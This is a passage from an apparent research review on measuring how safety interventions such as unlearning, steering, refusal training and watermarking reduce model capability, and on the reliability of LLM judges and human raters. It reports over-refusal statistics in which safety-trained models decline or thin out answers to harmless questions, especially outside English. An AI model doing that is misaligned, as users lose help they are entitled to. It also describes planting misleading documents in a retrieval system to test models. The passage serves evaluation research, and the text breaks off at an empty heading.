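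All this evidence comes from compression, which is not a safety intervention. The arithmetic of flips applies to any modified model, and safety researchers can count flips in answers they have already collected, but the effects may differ in size. Compression disturbs calculations throughout the model, while refusal training is meant to change its behaviour on particular requests, so the same number of flips could come with quite different losses for users. The gap between benchmarks and human ratings shows that a model can pass standard tests while its writing gets noticeably worse. It is still unknown whether steering or refusal training produces a gap of similar size.

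### Measuring what is left after unlearning

Benchmarks are harder to design for unlearning because the model is supposed to lose some knowledge and keep the rest. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. They took a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on questions and answers about all 200 and tried to make it forget a tenth of this material.

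The utility score, which is meant to show how well the model still works, has two parts. The first, Model Utility, covers the invented authors that the model should remember, real authors, and general facts. For each of these, it combines the probability of the correct answer, the ROUGE overlap between the model's answer and a reference, and the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer. The second part comes from a classifier that detects gibberish in the model's responses to questions about the forgotten authors.

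Dorna and colleagues scale both parts so that the original model gets 1, and combine them with a harmonic mean. If $M$ is Model Utility and $F$ the fluency score from the gibberish detector, then

$$\text{utility} = \frac{2MF}{M+F}.$$

A harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of its two parts than an ordinary average does, so a method can't fully make up for gibberish with good factual recall. But readers can't tell from the result which part fell, and users would experience the two kinds of damage very differently. For example, the method GradDiff got a utility of 0.79, which could mean intact knowledge and a fluency score of 0.65, or perfectly fluent text and a Model Utility of 0.65.

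The detector checks the model's writing, which MMLU doesn't, but only on questions about forgotten material, so it would miss nonsense on other topics. It could also pass a fluent answer that was false or needlessly evasive. Model Utility is also narrow, because it tests factual recall but not reasoning, following instructions or writing long answers. The toolkit can run MMLU and other general benchmarks, but the utility score in this comparison doesn't include them.

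How a study combines utility with other goals can also hide damage to capability. Dorna and colleagues ranked GradDiff last of eight methods on forgetting, privacy and utility combined. When they left out privacy, it ranked first, because its forgetting score of 0.97 outweighed the loss of a fifth of the model's utility.

Dorna and colleagues also released more than 450 models for checking the metrics. They trained 30 models on the facts to be forgotten and 30 without them, and tested how well 12 metrics of forgetting separated the two groups. When one model is drawn at random from each group, the model trained on the facts has the higher ROUGE score 79% of the time and the higher truth ratio score 95% of the time. They then tested whether the metrics stayed reliable after quantizing about 400 unlearned models or retraining them on the forgotten facts.

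This validation doesn't test the utility score, which Dorna and colleagues used only to remove models whose utility had fallen by more than 20%. If the score missed some kind of damage, badly damaged models could have stayed in the test. ROUGE, probability and the truth ratio are also components of Model Utility, so their results as metrics of forgetting are weak evidence of how well they detect missing facts. But those models had either seen the facts in training or not, and a partial loss of knowledge would be harder to detect.

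In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) extended the validation to 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models. They again tested only whether the metrics detected forgetting, and they required each model to keep at least 80% of its utility. They noticed, however, that quantization can worsen a model's writing, which lowers its ROUGE score even if the model retains the same knowledge. This damage can then look like successful unlearning on a metric of forgetting. To validate the utility score in the same way, researchers would need models with known amounts of damage and human ratings of their answers to ordinary questions.

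## Language models as judges of fluency and helpfulness

An LLM judge can read a whole answer and assess qualities that have no answer key, such as whether advice is useful. Unlike ROUGE, it needs no reference text, and it can mark down repetitive text that gets a good perplexity score. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) reports a clear case of perplexity and an LLM judge disagreeing about diffusion language models, which start from blanks or noise and refine a whole text over many steps. The study steered the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA towards combinations of positive sentiment, informal style and sport. With constant steering throughout, average perplexity improved from 7.1 to 5.3, but the average fluency rating from Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 3.56 to 2.20 out of 5.

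LLM judges were also the best at ranking whole systems at WMT25. But a judge must treat the original and modified models alike to measure a capability cost, and it can fail to do so in several ways.

### Rating one answer or choosing between two

Some judges rate one answer at a time, on a scale such as 0 to 2 or 1 to 5. Researchers average the ratings for each version of the model and take the difference as the loss in points. A coarse scale can miss a small loss, and if both versions nearly always get full marks, the measured loss will be close to zero.

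Other judges compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. This is more sensitive because the comparison can reveal that one answer leaves something out. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, two versions of a model explained how to test security cameras, one listing 10 checks and the other 14. GPT-5-mini rated the longer list slightly better because it included extra checks, such as alarm connections. Both answers would probably have received full marks on a three-point scale. A user might not notice the difference, or might prefer the shorter list.

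A win rate measures how often one version is better but not by how much. A model whose answers are always slightly worse than the original's can lose every comparison. A model that gives equally good answers 90% of the time and gibberish the other 10% loses only 55%, if ties count as half a win for each side. Most users would prefer the first model.

### Position, length and style

Judges can favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose two versions of a model are equally good, and a judge compares 100 pairs of their answers. In 40 close pairs the judge always picks the first answer, and each version wins half of the other 60. If the original model's answer always comes first, the original wins 70% of the comparisons. Judging every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, brings the result back to 50%. Randomising the order also gives 50% on average, but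 in this example it adds random error of about three points. Yoon and colleagues judged each pair in both orders in their main experiment, and once, in random order, in two follow-up checks.

Length is harder to control for because longer answers often contain more information, and a judge that prefers them may be rewarding the information or only the length. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the largest differences they had found between languages shrank by roughly 30%. But if safety training shortens answers by making a model leave out useful details, comparing only answers of similar length hides part of the real loss in capability. It is best to report results both with and without this restriction.

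A judge may also prefer text that resembles its own writing. The summarization study by Liu and colleagues excluded each judge's verdicts on its own summaries from the win rates, which removes the most obvious form of this bias. When a judge compares a model with a modified copy, the bias should mostly cancel because the two usually write alike, unless the intervention changes the style. For example, if developers train a model on safety examples written by a GPT model, a GPT judge may rate it higher for sounding like the judge, which can hide a loss of quality. A second judge from a different developer is a better safeguard against this than a larger one from the same developer.

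### The AxBench score

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, introduced a scoring method that later steering studies have reused. Their benchmark, AxBench, tests ways of making a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. An LLM judge gives every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three qualities: how well the answer includes the concept ($C$), how well it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

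$$O = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero.

This formula penalises gibberish heavily, but it lets a higher concept score compensate for a lower fluency score. An answer that scores 1 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 2 for fluency gets 1.5 overall. If stronger steering raises the concept score to 2 and lowers fluency to 1, the overall score is still 1.5. Measuring how much steering reduces fluency therefore requires looking at the fluency score separately.

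The fluency scale is also coarse. In the version that Yang and colleagues used, a score of 2 covers both flawless text and text with minor issues, and a score of 1 covers text with noticeable errors or awkward phrasing. An intervention that introduced minor issues into flawless text could leave the average score at 2.

To choose how strongly to steer, Wu and colleagues split the instructions into two halves, picked the strength that scored best on one half and reported its score on the other. This prevents a strength from winning because it happened to suit a few instructions. But the same judge scores both halves, so a strength can still win because the judge gives too small a penalty for the damage from steering.

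Judges may also be less reliable in some languages than in others. Yang and colleagues tested steering on prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Steering often remained effective outside English, but fluency and relevance to the instruction tended to fall more than they did in English. Validating judges only in English couldn't establish how much of that extra loss a Korean or Italian reader would notice.

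### What a check on 30 outputs can establish

Researchers often validate a judge on a few dozen outputs per condition. For example, five people might rate the same 30 steered outputs for fluency. If their ratings correlate with each other at 0.57 on average, and the judge's correlate with theirs at 0.58, the judge seems to rate fluency as well as a person does.

With only 30 outputs, however, a correlation of 0.58 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.28 to 0.78. Adding raters makes the human scores less noisy but doesn't make the 30 outputs more representative. A few completely collapsed outputs in the sample can also produce most of the correlation through the outlier effect.

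A judge can match human agreement and still be noisy. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, a judge that measured what the raters have in common without any noise would correlate with each of them at about 0.75 (the square root of 0.57). A judge that correlates with them at 0.58 is roughly as noisy as one more rater. It can still be very useful, because it can rate thousands of outputs and most of the noise will average out.

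Averaging over more outputs doesn't remove a judge's bias, and a sample this small provides little evidence about it. Suppose 15 of the 30 outputs come from the original model and 15 from the modified one, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points on the 0-to-2 scale. The difference between its average errors on the two versions then has a standard error of 0.18 points. The check couldn't rule out that the judge's bias differs between the versions by a third of a point, which is larger than many of the losses a researcher would want to detect.

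Larger checks, such as the one by Macocco and colleagues (1,200 texts, kappa of 0.62), are more reassuring. But to measure how much an intervention reduces capability, researchers need the average difference between the judge's ratings and people's ratings for each version of the model, which a single overall figure doesn't provide.

### Disagreement in the middle of the scale

Zhou and colleagues checked their judge on 100 outputs, balanced across four diffusion models and the five possible fluency ratings. Two of the researchers read each output alongside the judge's rating and marked whether they agreed with the rating. When their marks differed, they discussed the output and agreed on a verdict.

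They accepted 73% of the fluency ratings overall, including at least 78% of those at the ends of the scale but only 55% of the 3s. If the sample contained 20 outputs at each rating, 55% is 11 out of 20, with a confidence interval from about 34% to 74%. The low figure could therefore be partly due to chance, but it is also expected, because broken text and excellent text are both easier to recognise than text that is slightly off.

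The human verdicts weren't fully reliable either. Before discussion, the two researchers gave the same verdict on 66% of the fluency ratings, with a kappa of 0.24. They also saw the judge's number first, which may have led them to accept some ratings they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The 73% is therefore probably higher than it would have been if they had rated the texts blind.

Zhou and colleagues argue that errors in the middle of the scale matter little for their purpose. They mainly used the ratings to reject settings where fluency fell below half of the unsteered model's, which only requires a judge to recognise severe damage.

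A judge can understate mild damage more than severe damage, because mild damage leaves text in the middle of the scale, where ratings can be less accurate. Suppose that text deserving a 4 gets an average rating of 3.9, text deserving a 1 gets 1.1, and text deserving a 3 gets 3.3 because the judge rates many such texts 4. When quality falls from 4 to 1, the average rating falls by 2.8 points, or 93% of the true loss. When quality falls from 4 to 3, it falls by only 0.6 points, or 60% of the true loss.

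These numbers are invented, and the real errors might be harmless. If the judge rates as many mediocre texts too low as too high, the errors cancel in the average. An agreement rate of 55% doesn't show whether this happens, so a validation should also report how often the judge rates texts too high and how often too low.

Some differences in the same study are small enough for this to matter. For SEDD, a model with 124 million parameters, the average fluency rating was 2.23 without steering, 2.00 with constant steering, and 2.17 when Zhou and colleagues concentrated the steering on the steps at which each attribute takes shape. An error of a tenth of a point would be enough to double or erase the second method's apparent loss of 0.06 points.

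### Several judges and the wrong language

Some researchers combine several judges. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) looked for internal features associated with harmful or harmless answers in three models and eight languages. They then changed some of these features for a few of the languages, including Hindi and Vietnamese. Three LLM judges sorted the resulting answers into four classes, from completely broken to highly fluent, and the majority vote set each answer's class. The researchers verified the majority labels on 50 answers per language.

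Voting helps if the judges make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority verdict on a two-way choice about 90% of the time, provided their errors are independent. Voting doesn't correct errors that all the judges share.

One of Upadhyaya and Sikdar's results also shows why fluency needs a precise definition. They replaced some safety features for Vietnamese with the corresponding features for Chinese, and Qwen2.5 largely stopped answering in Vietnamese. The share of lines in the right language fell by 61 percentage points, but the judges put 64% of the answers in the highest fluency class. Some of those answers were probably fluent text in the wrong language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar could detect this problem because they had also run a language detector.

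### Over-refusal and the losses it doesn't count

Helpfulness is harder to judge than fluency, and the simplest way to measure a loss of it is to count refusals of harmless requests. The count is easy to understand, and users certainly notice refusals, but every other response counts as a success. Under the instructions that Yoon and colleagues used for detecting refusals, any attempt to respond counts as an answer, however inaccurate or irrelevant. A model could therefore replace its detailed answers with vague ones without changing its refusal rate.

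Yoon and colleagues therefore also used a pairwise judge. Their four safety-trained models and the counterparts, copies that no longer refuse, answered 300 harmless questions that look sensitive, 100 from each of three collections, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini chose the more helpful answer. Its instructions told it not to reward refusals or moralising and not to consider whether an answer complied with any policy. The cost in language $L$ is

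$$\mathrm{Cost}_L = P(\text{the judge prefers the counterpart's answer} \mid L),$$

which Yoon and colleagues estimated as a win rate, with clear wins counting for more than slight ones.

The results for Gemma 3 show what this adds to a refusal count. "Extra refusals" are the safety-trained model's refusal rate minus the counterpart's, and "other languages" is the average of the other five:

| Questions | Extra refusals, English (points) | Extra refusals, other languages (points) | Cost, English (%) | Cost, other languages (%) |
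|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 14 | 15 | 21 | 35 |
| OR-Bench | 1 | 7 | 8 | 27 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 22 | 42 | 24 | 48 |

Each extra refusal per 100 questions can raise the capability cost by at most about one point, which happens when a certain win for the safety-trained model becomes a certain loss. Refusals can therefore explain only about one point of the 14-point gap between English and the other languages on XSTest, and about six points out of 20 on OR-Bench. They could explain most of the gap on OR-Bench-Hard, whose questions come closest to being harmful.

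It is less clear what the remaining loss consists of. When neither version refused, another model, GPT-4.1, labelled the reasons in the judge's explanation of each choice. The most common were practical detail and breadth of coverage. Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses information, but the labels are better evidence of what this judge rewards than of what safety training removes. They describe why the winning answer won, whichever version wrote it, and the judge's instructions included looking for missing information.

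Some refusals on OR-Bench-Hard may not be a capability cost. One question is about how people made homemade explosives in historical conflicts. Llama 3.3 refused, its counterpart gave an overview, and the judge strongly preferred the overview. A developer might have intended the refusal, but the judge can't determine whether this is so because its instructions exclude that consideration.

### What a cost below 50% means

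Two identical models would have a cost of about 50%, not zero. A lower figure means that the judge preferred the safety-trained model overall. These are the averages over the three question sets:

| Model | Cost, English (%) | Cost, other languages (%) | Difference (points) | Difference in pairs of similar length (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4 | 39.4 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
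| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

In 18 of the 24 combinations of model and language, the judge rated the safety-trained model more helpful than its counterpart. The study is therefore better evidence that the effects of safety training differ between languages than that the training made these models less helpful.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently reduces capability more in other languages than in English. Their averages support this for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but show almost no difference for Llama and the reverse for Qwen3. They attribute the Qwen3 result to safety training failing to take effect outside English. Their safety test gives this explanation little support, because the training lowered Qwen3's rate of unsafe answers by 72 percentage points in English and by 65 to 72 points in the other languages.

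Answer length explains part of the differences. The answers from Gemma's counterpart were a median of 0.71 times as long as the safety-trained model's in English, and 0.94 to 1.07 times as long in the other languages. A judge that favours long answers would therefore underrate the counterpart mainly in English, which would make the capability cost in English look low and the gap look large. To check this, Yoon and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 66% of pairs in which neither answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. About 70% of the gap remained for Gemma and Qwen2.5 (last column of the table).

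### Agreement with speakers of three languages

To validate the judge, Yoon and colleagues asked one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese to compare about 100 pairs of answers without seeing its verdicts:

| Language | Same verdict, including ties (%) | Cohen's kappa | Same winner when neither called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78 | 0.66 | 53 of 57 |
| Korean | 77 | 0.63 | 65 of 74 |
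| Chinese | 77 | 0.65 | 60 of 67 |

This is good agreement for a task with no definite answers, and it is almost the same in all three languages. If the judge understood Korean much less well than English, agreement would probably have been lower in Korean. Most disagreements were about whether one answer was better or the two were equal. The judge and the person chose opposite winners in only 20 of 292 comparisons.

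Those 20 cases could still matter if they all favoured the same version. If the four English cases all lowered the measured cost and the nine Korean cases all raised it, they would add about 13 points to the gap between the two languages, which is more than Qwen2.5's gap for Korean (12 points) but less than Gemma's (20). Such an extreme pattern is unlikely, and calculating the cost from the human verdicts on the same pairs would show whether anything like it had happened.

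With one rater per language, nobody can tell how often two Korean speakers would have agreed. Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai had no raters. Yoon and colleagues used two automatic checks that partly fill this gap. They translated Chinese, Korean and Thai answers into English and had GPT-5-mini judge them again, and the average win rate changed by less than one point. This suggests that the judge can follow the content in those languages, but translation may also have removed awkward phrasing that a native speaker would dislike.

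They also repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5.2, a stronger judge. The pattern held, though the gap between English and Korean shrank from 12.7 points to 10.5, and the gap between English and Thai from 9.6 to 7.9. Both judges come from OpenAI, so they may share biases that another developer's model wouldn't have.

### Whether the counterpart is a fair baseline

The ideal baseline would be the same model trained the same way except for safety. The counterparts that Yoon and colleagues used only approximate this, because they are also slightly worse at ordinary tasks. On multilingual tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, they scored lower than the safety-trained models by 0.4 points for Llama and by almost 4 points for Gemma and Qwen3. A weaker baseline wins fewer comparisons, which makes the cost of safety training look too small and may be one reason why so many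 of the costs are below 50%.

The comparison between languages could be skewed if the counterpart was worse than the original by more in some languages than in others. Gemma's counterpart was 2.5 points worse than the original in English and 3.0 to 4.8 points worse in the other five languages. This should have made the gap between English and the others look smaller, so it can't explain Gemma's result. Qwen2.5's counterpart was 2.5 points worse in English but only 0.3 to 1.4 points worse in the other languages, which could have enlarged the gap a little.

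Yoon and colleagues also compared the versions on 300 ordinary requests that shouldn't trigger any safety behaviour. Qwen2.5's gap disappeared, as it should if safety behaviour had caused it. Gemma's gap fell from 19.3 points to 6.2, and the roughly one third that remained may come from the way the counterpart differs from the original.

Their most direct test avoids such counterparts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model twice. Both versions learned from the same 60,000 examples of multilingual instructions. One also received 20,000 more of these, while the other received 20,000 English safety examples. The judge preferred the version without safety examples 57.9% of the time in English, but only 39.5% to 43.8% of the time in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. (Both versions wrote broken Korean, so the researchers left Korean out.)

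The English figure is the study's best evidence of an absolute loss, because this baseline had no safety training to remove. The results also resemble those for the released Qwen3 model, where English had the largest loss too, so it is less likely that the counterparts produced the whole pattern. But the extra examples differed in language and source as well as in safety content, so part of the effect may be unrelated to safety. Qwen3 is also the family in which the gap is reversed, so the test doesn't confirm the results for Gemma and Qwen2.5.

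### Expressing a judged loss as lost training compute

A developer cannot tell how serious a drop in judged quality is from a win rate of 57.9% or a fall of half a point on a ten-point scale. Researchers can make the drop easier to interpret by converting it into lost training compute, much as they can convert a rise in loss into an effective model size. They have the same judge rate unmodified models from one family that differ in training compute, then find the amount of compute at which an unmodified model would get the modified model's rating.

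Suppose the full model gets a rating of 7.0 and a model trained with a quarter of the compute gets 6.0. If ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, a safety intervention that lowers the rating to 6.5 has the same effect on the rating as halving the training compute. A developer can weigh a halving of compute against the safety benefit more easily than a half-point drop in rating.

The conversion turns a small error in the rating into a large error in the compute estimate. If the rating of 6.5 has a standard error of 0.2, the modified model's effective compute could be anywhere from 29% to 86% of the original's. The judge's biases also distort the estimate. If the smaller models write shorter answers and the judge rates longer answers higher, the ratings exaggerate the benefit of compute, and the conversion underestimates the loss of effective compute from the intervention.

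### A danger that human raters didn't find

A judge can also report a large change where people see none. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions using documents from a search system. They planted misleading documents on topics such as health and finance and had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judge whether the final advice was dangerous.

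One of the tested prompts told the model to reconcile conflicting documents before giving advice. With Mistral-7B, this prompt raised the share of answers that the language model judge considered dangerous from 18.1% to 56.5%. People who rated a smaller sample considered 6.0% of answers dangerous without the prompt and 5.0% with it.

If the judge caught every dangerous answer, these figures imply that its false-alarm rate rose from about 13% to 54%. Yu and colleagues found that their judges often mistook a discussion of risks for dangerous advice, and a prompt about reconciling conflicting evidence encourages such discussions. This is differential error, because the change under study also changed how often the judge was wrong.

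The judge was a small model, and its agreement with people was poor from the start, with a kappa of 0.12. A 14-billion-parameter judge reached 0.38, and two people reached 0.66 with each other. Even the small judge got the direction of some effects right. Like the human raters, it found that permission to express uncertainty made Qwen2.5-7B's advice safer. The judges in the fluency and helpfulness studies are much stronger models, so the size of this failure is weak evidence of how large their errors are.

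This kind of failure is still relevant, although the judge rated danger rather than quality. Safety training often makes a model add warnings or discuss risks. A helpfulness judge would overstate the loss of capability if it wrongly counted warnings as partial refusals, and understate it if it wrongly counted them as thoroughness. Agreement on the original model's answers wouldn't reveal either error if those answers contained few warnings.

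### Missing verdicts

The judge may itself be a safety-trained model, which may refuse to score toxic text. If researchers drop the unscored outputs, they lose more from the original model than from the detoxified one, so the two averages no longer cover comparable text.

Suppose 10% of the original model's outputs are toxic and deserve an average fluency rating of 3.0, while the rest deserve 4.5. The true average is 4.35. After detoxification, only 1% are toxic, still deserving 3.0, and the rest deserve 4.35, so the true average barely changes, to 4.34. But if the judge skips every toxic output, the measured average falls from 4.50 to 4.35, and detoxification appears to reduce fluency by 0.15 points. If the toxic outputs were more fluent than the rest, skipping them would bias the comparison in detoxification's favor and could hide a real loss.

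Researchers can guard against this by reporting how many verdicts are missing for each version and having people rate a sample of the outputs without verdicts. Yoon and colleagues averaged only valid verdicts, but missing verdicts are unlikely to explain their results, because their length analysis has 7,200 judged pairs, the full number expected from four models, six languages and 300 questions.

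## How far human ratings can serve as the standard

In metric validation, an LLM judge's disagreement with a human rater counts as the judge's error. This is fair only if the rater could detect the damage to the answer. A native speaker can spot a repeated phrase or a refusal within seconds, but finding a wrong date takes a search, and noticing that an answer leaves out the best treatment for a disease takes medical knowledge. Translation researchers encountered this problem when professionals ranked systems differently from crowd workers. The problem can be worse with chatbot answers, because raters often have no source text to check them against.

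### What untrained raters look at

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowd workers to read five texts each and guess whether a person or a language model had written them. The texts were stories, local news articles and recipes. Raters who saw texts by GPT-2 and by people guessed correctly 57.9% of the time. When the model was GPT-3, raters guessed correctly 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, but they still chose "definitely" human or "definitely" machine for about half of the texts.

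The raters' explanations suggest why they did so badly. In a sample of 150, comments about form, such as spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as comments about content. GPT-3 writes fluently, so form did little to distinguish its text from human writing. Raters even disagreed about whether spelling mistakes were a sign of a human or a machine.

Clark and colleagues then gave new raters three practice texts with the answers explained. Comments about the texts' content rose from 25% to 50% of the total, but accuracy rose only to 55%. Brief training therefore changed what raters paid attention to more than it improved their guesses.

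Guessing who wrote a text is a different task from rating its quality, and a very good machine-written text should fool people. The explanations for those guesses still matter for measuring a capability cost, because an intervention can damage knowledge or reasoning while leaving spelling and style intact.

### Confident wording and factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested which errors raters notice. One group of crowd workers gave 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides an overall score from 1 to 5. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

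Refusals lowered overall human ratings the most, while factual errors and errors that misrepresented the request lowered them much less. The raters also agreed with each other far more about refusals (0.94 on a scale that corrects for chance) than about factual errors (0.64). An overall human rating is therefore likely to reveal over-refusal but may barely change when an intervention makes a model less accurate.

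Asking raters about each error separately only partly helps. As a check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the same model had written for a different request, which made them irrelevant but no less factually accurate. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. A bad overall impression seems to have affected how they judged accuracy and consistency.

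In a second experiment, hidden instructions made models write either assertively or cautiously. The researchers carefully annotated 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared the results with the crowd workers'. Crowd workers missed factual errors, especially in assertive text. They reported a higher rate of factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, but the researchers found a lower rate. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

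The researchers had predicted that assertiveness would bias the raters, so their annotations are an imperfect standard. But this bias matters for safety interventions, which often make models more cautious. Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain a factual error and raters find half of these. After safety training the true rate is 15%, but the hesitant wording makes raters suspicious and they find 80% of the errors. The measured error rate rises from 10% to 12%, so the improvement looks like a loss. Human ratings, like automatic scores, can therefore have differential error.

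Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Better answers may sound more confident, so this correlation doesn't show that raters reward a confident tone for its own sake.

### Steered text rated by 190 people

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, collected over 7,000 human ratings of text from a steered model. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model towards six emotions at eight strengths, including zero, on 19 prompts. Ten people read all the texts for each prompt and rated their comprehensibility from 0 to 7. These are the averages for three of the emotions, with standard deviations in brackets:

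| Steering strength | Anger | Disgust | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.91 (1.33) | 5.83 (1.52) | 5.79 (1.55) |
| 0.10 | 5.79 (1.51) | 5.87 (1.49) | 5.84 (1.43) |
| 0.15 | 5.66 (1.68) | 5.70 (1.72) | 5.69 (1.61) |
| 0.20 | 5.58 (1.62) | 4.97 (2.05) | 5.43 (1.91) |
| 0.30 | 5.00 (2.02) | 3.47 (2.41) | 4.90 (2.01) |
| 0.35 | 4.10 (2.33) | 2.77 (2.47) | 4.11 (2.30) |

The top row shows how noisy the ratings are. The same people rated the same unsteered texts for every emotion, yet the averages differ by up to 0.12 points. At a strength of 0.15, the averages are 0.10 to 0.25 points below the unsteered ones, so the ratings are weak evidence on whether mild steering does slight damage. At 0.30, the damage is unmistakable for disgust and clear for the other two emotions.

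Raters also disagreed more as steering got stronger. Part of this spread comes from the prompts, since some texts may have become unreadable while others did not. Some also comes from the raters themselves, who received no definition of comprehensibility and may have understood it differently.

An LLM judge also rated the texts. Diallo and colleagues report that its scores varied markedly less than people's, but they don't give a figure. A judge that gave every text the same score would show no variation, so low variation isn't evidence of accuracy. The judge was also the model that wrote the texts, so it may have been lenient towards its own style.

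The study's abstract reports a correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic ratings of quality. In the body, this figure is the average correlation for emotion intensity, and the automatic scores come from an emotion classifier. For comprehensibility, Diallo and colleagues show that human and LLM ratings begin to fall at about the same strength, but they give no correlation. This supports using the LLM judge to find where text starts to break down, but not to measure small losses.

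Averaging makes human ratings much more reliable. If $r$ is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters is roughly

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

For ratings of anger intensity, the reliability of a single rater was 0.33. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.83 for the average of ten raters, close to the 0.79 that the study found. But averaging can't correct a bias that the raters share, such as a tendency to trust confident wording.

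Comprehensibility ratings also can't detect a change in content. When steered towards anger and asked for a typical day for a family in the 1980s, the model described a mother who washes everything by hand because she can't afford a washing machine. The text is easy to follow, but it no longer describes a typical family.

### What thumbs-up rates show about watermarking

Watermarking gives AI-written text a hidden statistical mark that a detector can find later. It isn't a safety intervention in the sense used here, because it isn't meant to reduce harmful output. But like some detoxification methods, it changes how a model picks its words, and researchers have collected far more human ratings of watermarked text than of detoxified or steered text.

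One kind of watermark uses a secret key to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list" at each step and makes those tokens more likely. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of token $x$, and $g(x)$ is 1 for green tokens and 0 for others, the new probability is

$$p'(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\delta g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{\delta g(y)}},$$

where $\delta$ sets the strength. Suppose the best next token has a probability of 90% but isn't green, and all the alternatives are. At a strength of 2 its probability falls to 55%, and at a strength of 4 to 14%. A strong watermark of this kind can force a model into poor word choices.

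In its simplest form, Google's SynthID-Text instead draws two candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and keeps the one that scores higher under the key. The scores are effectively random, so either candidate is equally likely to be kept, and each token keeps its original probability when averaged over keys. The full method runs many such rounds as a tournament.

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, tested this version on users of Gemini, Google's chatbot. They sent a random share of requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, and analysed about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant.

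This is strong evidence against an obvious loss of quality. The users had real requests, and random assignment kept harder questions from going mainly to one version. But the number of responses overstates the amount of evidence, because most users never click either button and the paper doesn't report how many did. If users rated one response in 1,000, and three quarters of the ratings were positive, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about ±1.2 percentage points. If they rated one in 100, it would be about ±0.4 points.

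Both rates are also shares of the feedback received, so they would stay the same if a change led users to give half as many ratings of each kind. Like benchmark averages, they would hardly change if the model became much worse at handling a rare type of request.

Each user also saw only one answer, so missing details were hard to notice, and users could easily have given a thumbs-up to a confidently stated factual error. The test didn't include a third version known to be slightly worse, which would have shown how sensitive the ratings were. The detoxification study by Welbl and colleagues also lacked such a control for its human ratings.

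Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, add that Google ran the test itself and published only aggregate results, and that nobody has replicated it. They also describe a newer dispute over Anthropic's watermark, which is based on SynthID-Text and applied to all text from Claude models released after 2 August 2026. Users complained that it would make the output worse, especially code, while Anthropic said it had no practical effect on quality. Anthropic hasn't released matching outputs with and without the watermark, so outsiders can't settle the question. The complaints are weak evidence of damage, because the users knew about the watermark and had no unmarked version for comparison.

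Nemecek and colleagues therefore tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two other models. On prose, the watermark had no more effect than changing the random seed. On code, the share of correct answers fell by three percentage points for one model and did not measurably fall for the other.

### Side-by-side ratings of watermarked text

Dathathri and colleagues also had people compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions, and found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

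Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, tested a watermark developed at Meta. Three raters compared the watermarked and unwatermarked answers in each of 6,000 pairs, written in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi or Japanese. All the raters had postgraduate education and native-level fluency. By majority vote, with split votes counted as ties, 79% of the pairs were ties. Raters preferred the watermarked answer in 643 of the remaining pairs and the unwatermarked answer in 620.

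Sander and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions. They then used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. They set the margin at five percentage points between the two versions' shares of wins, counting ties in the total. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to +1.4 points, well inside that margin. For Arabic alone, the data narrowly failed to rule out a difference of five points.

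With the same watermark, accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 97.0% to 93.3%. Whenever only the watermarked program failed, it lacked a line that imports a tool it needed. A casual reader would easily overlook the missing line, but the program doesn't run without it. Sander and colleagues think different seeds and keys can produce benchmark differences this large, so the watermark may not have caused the failures.

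### The judge that found a loss

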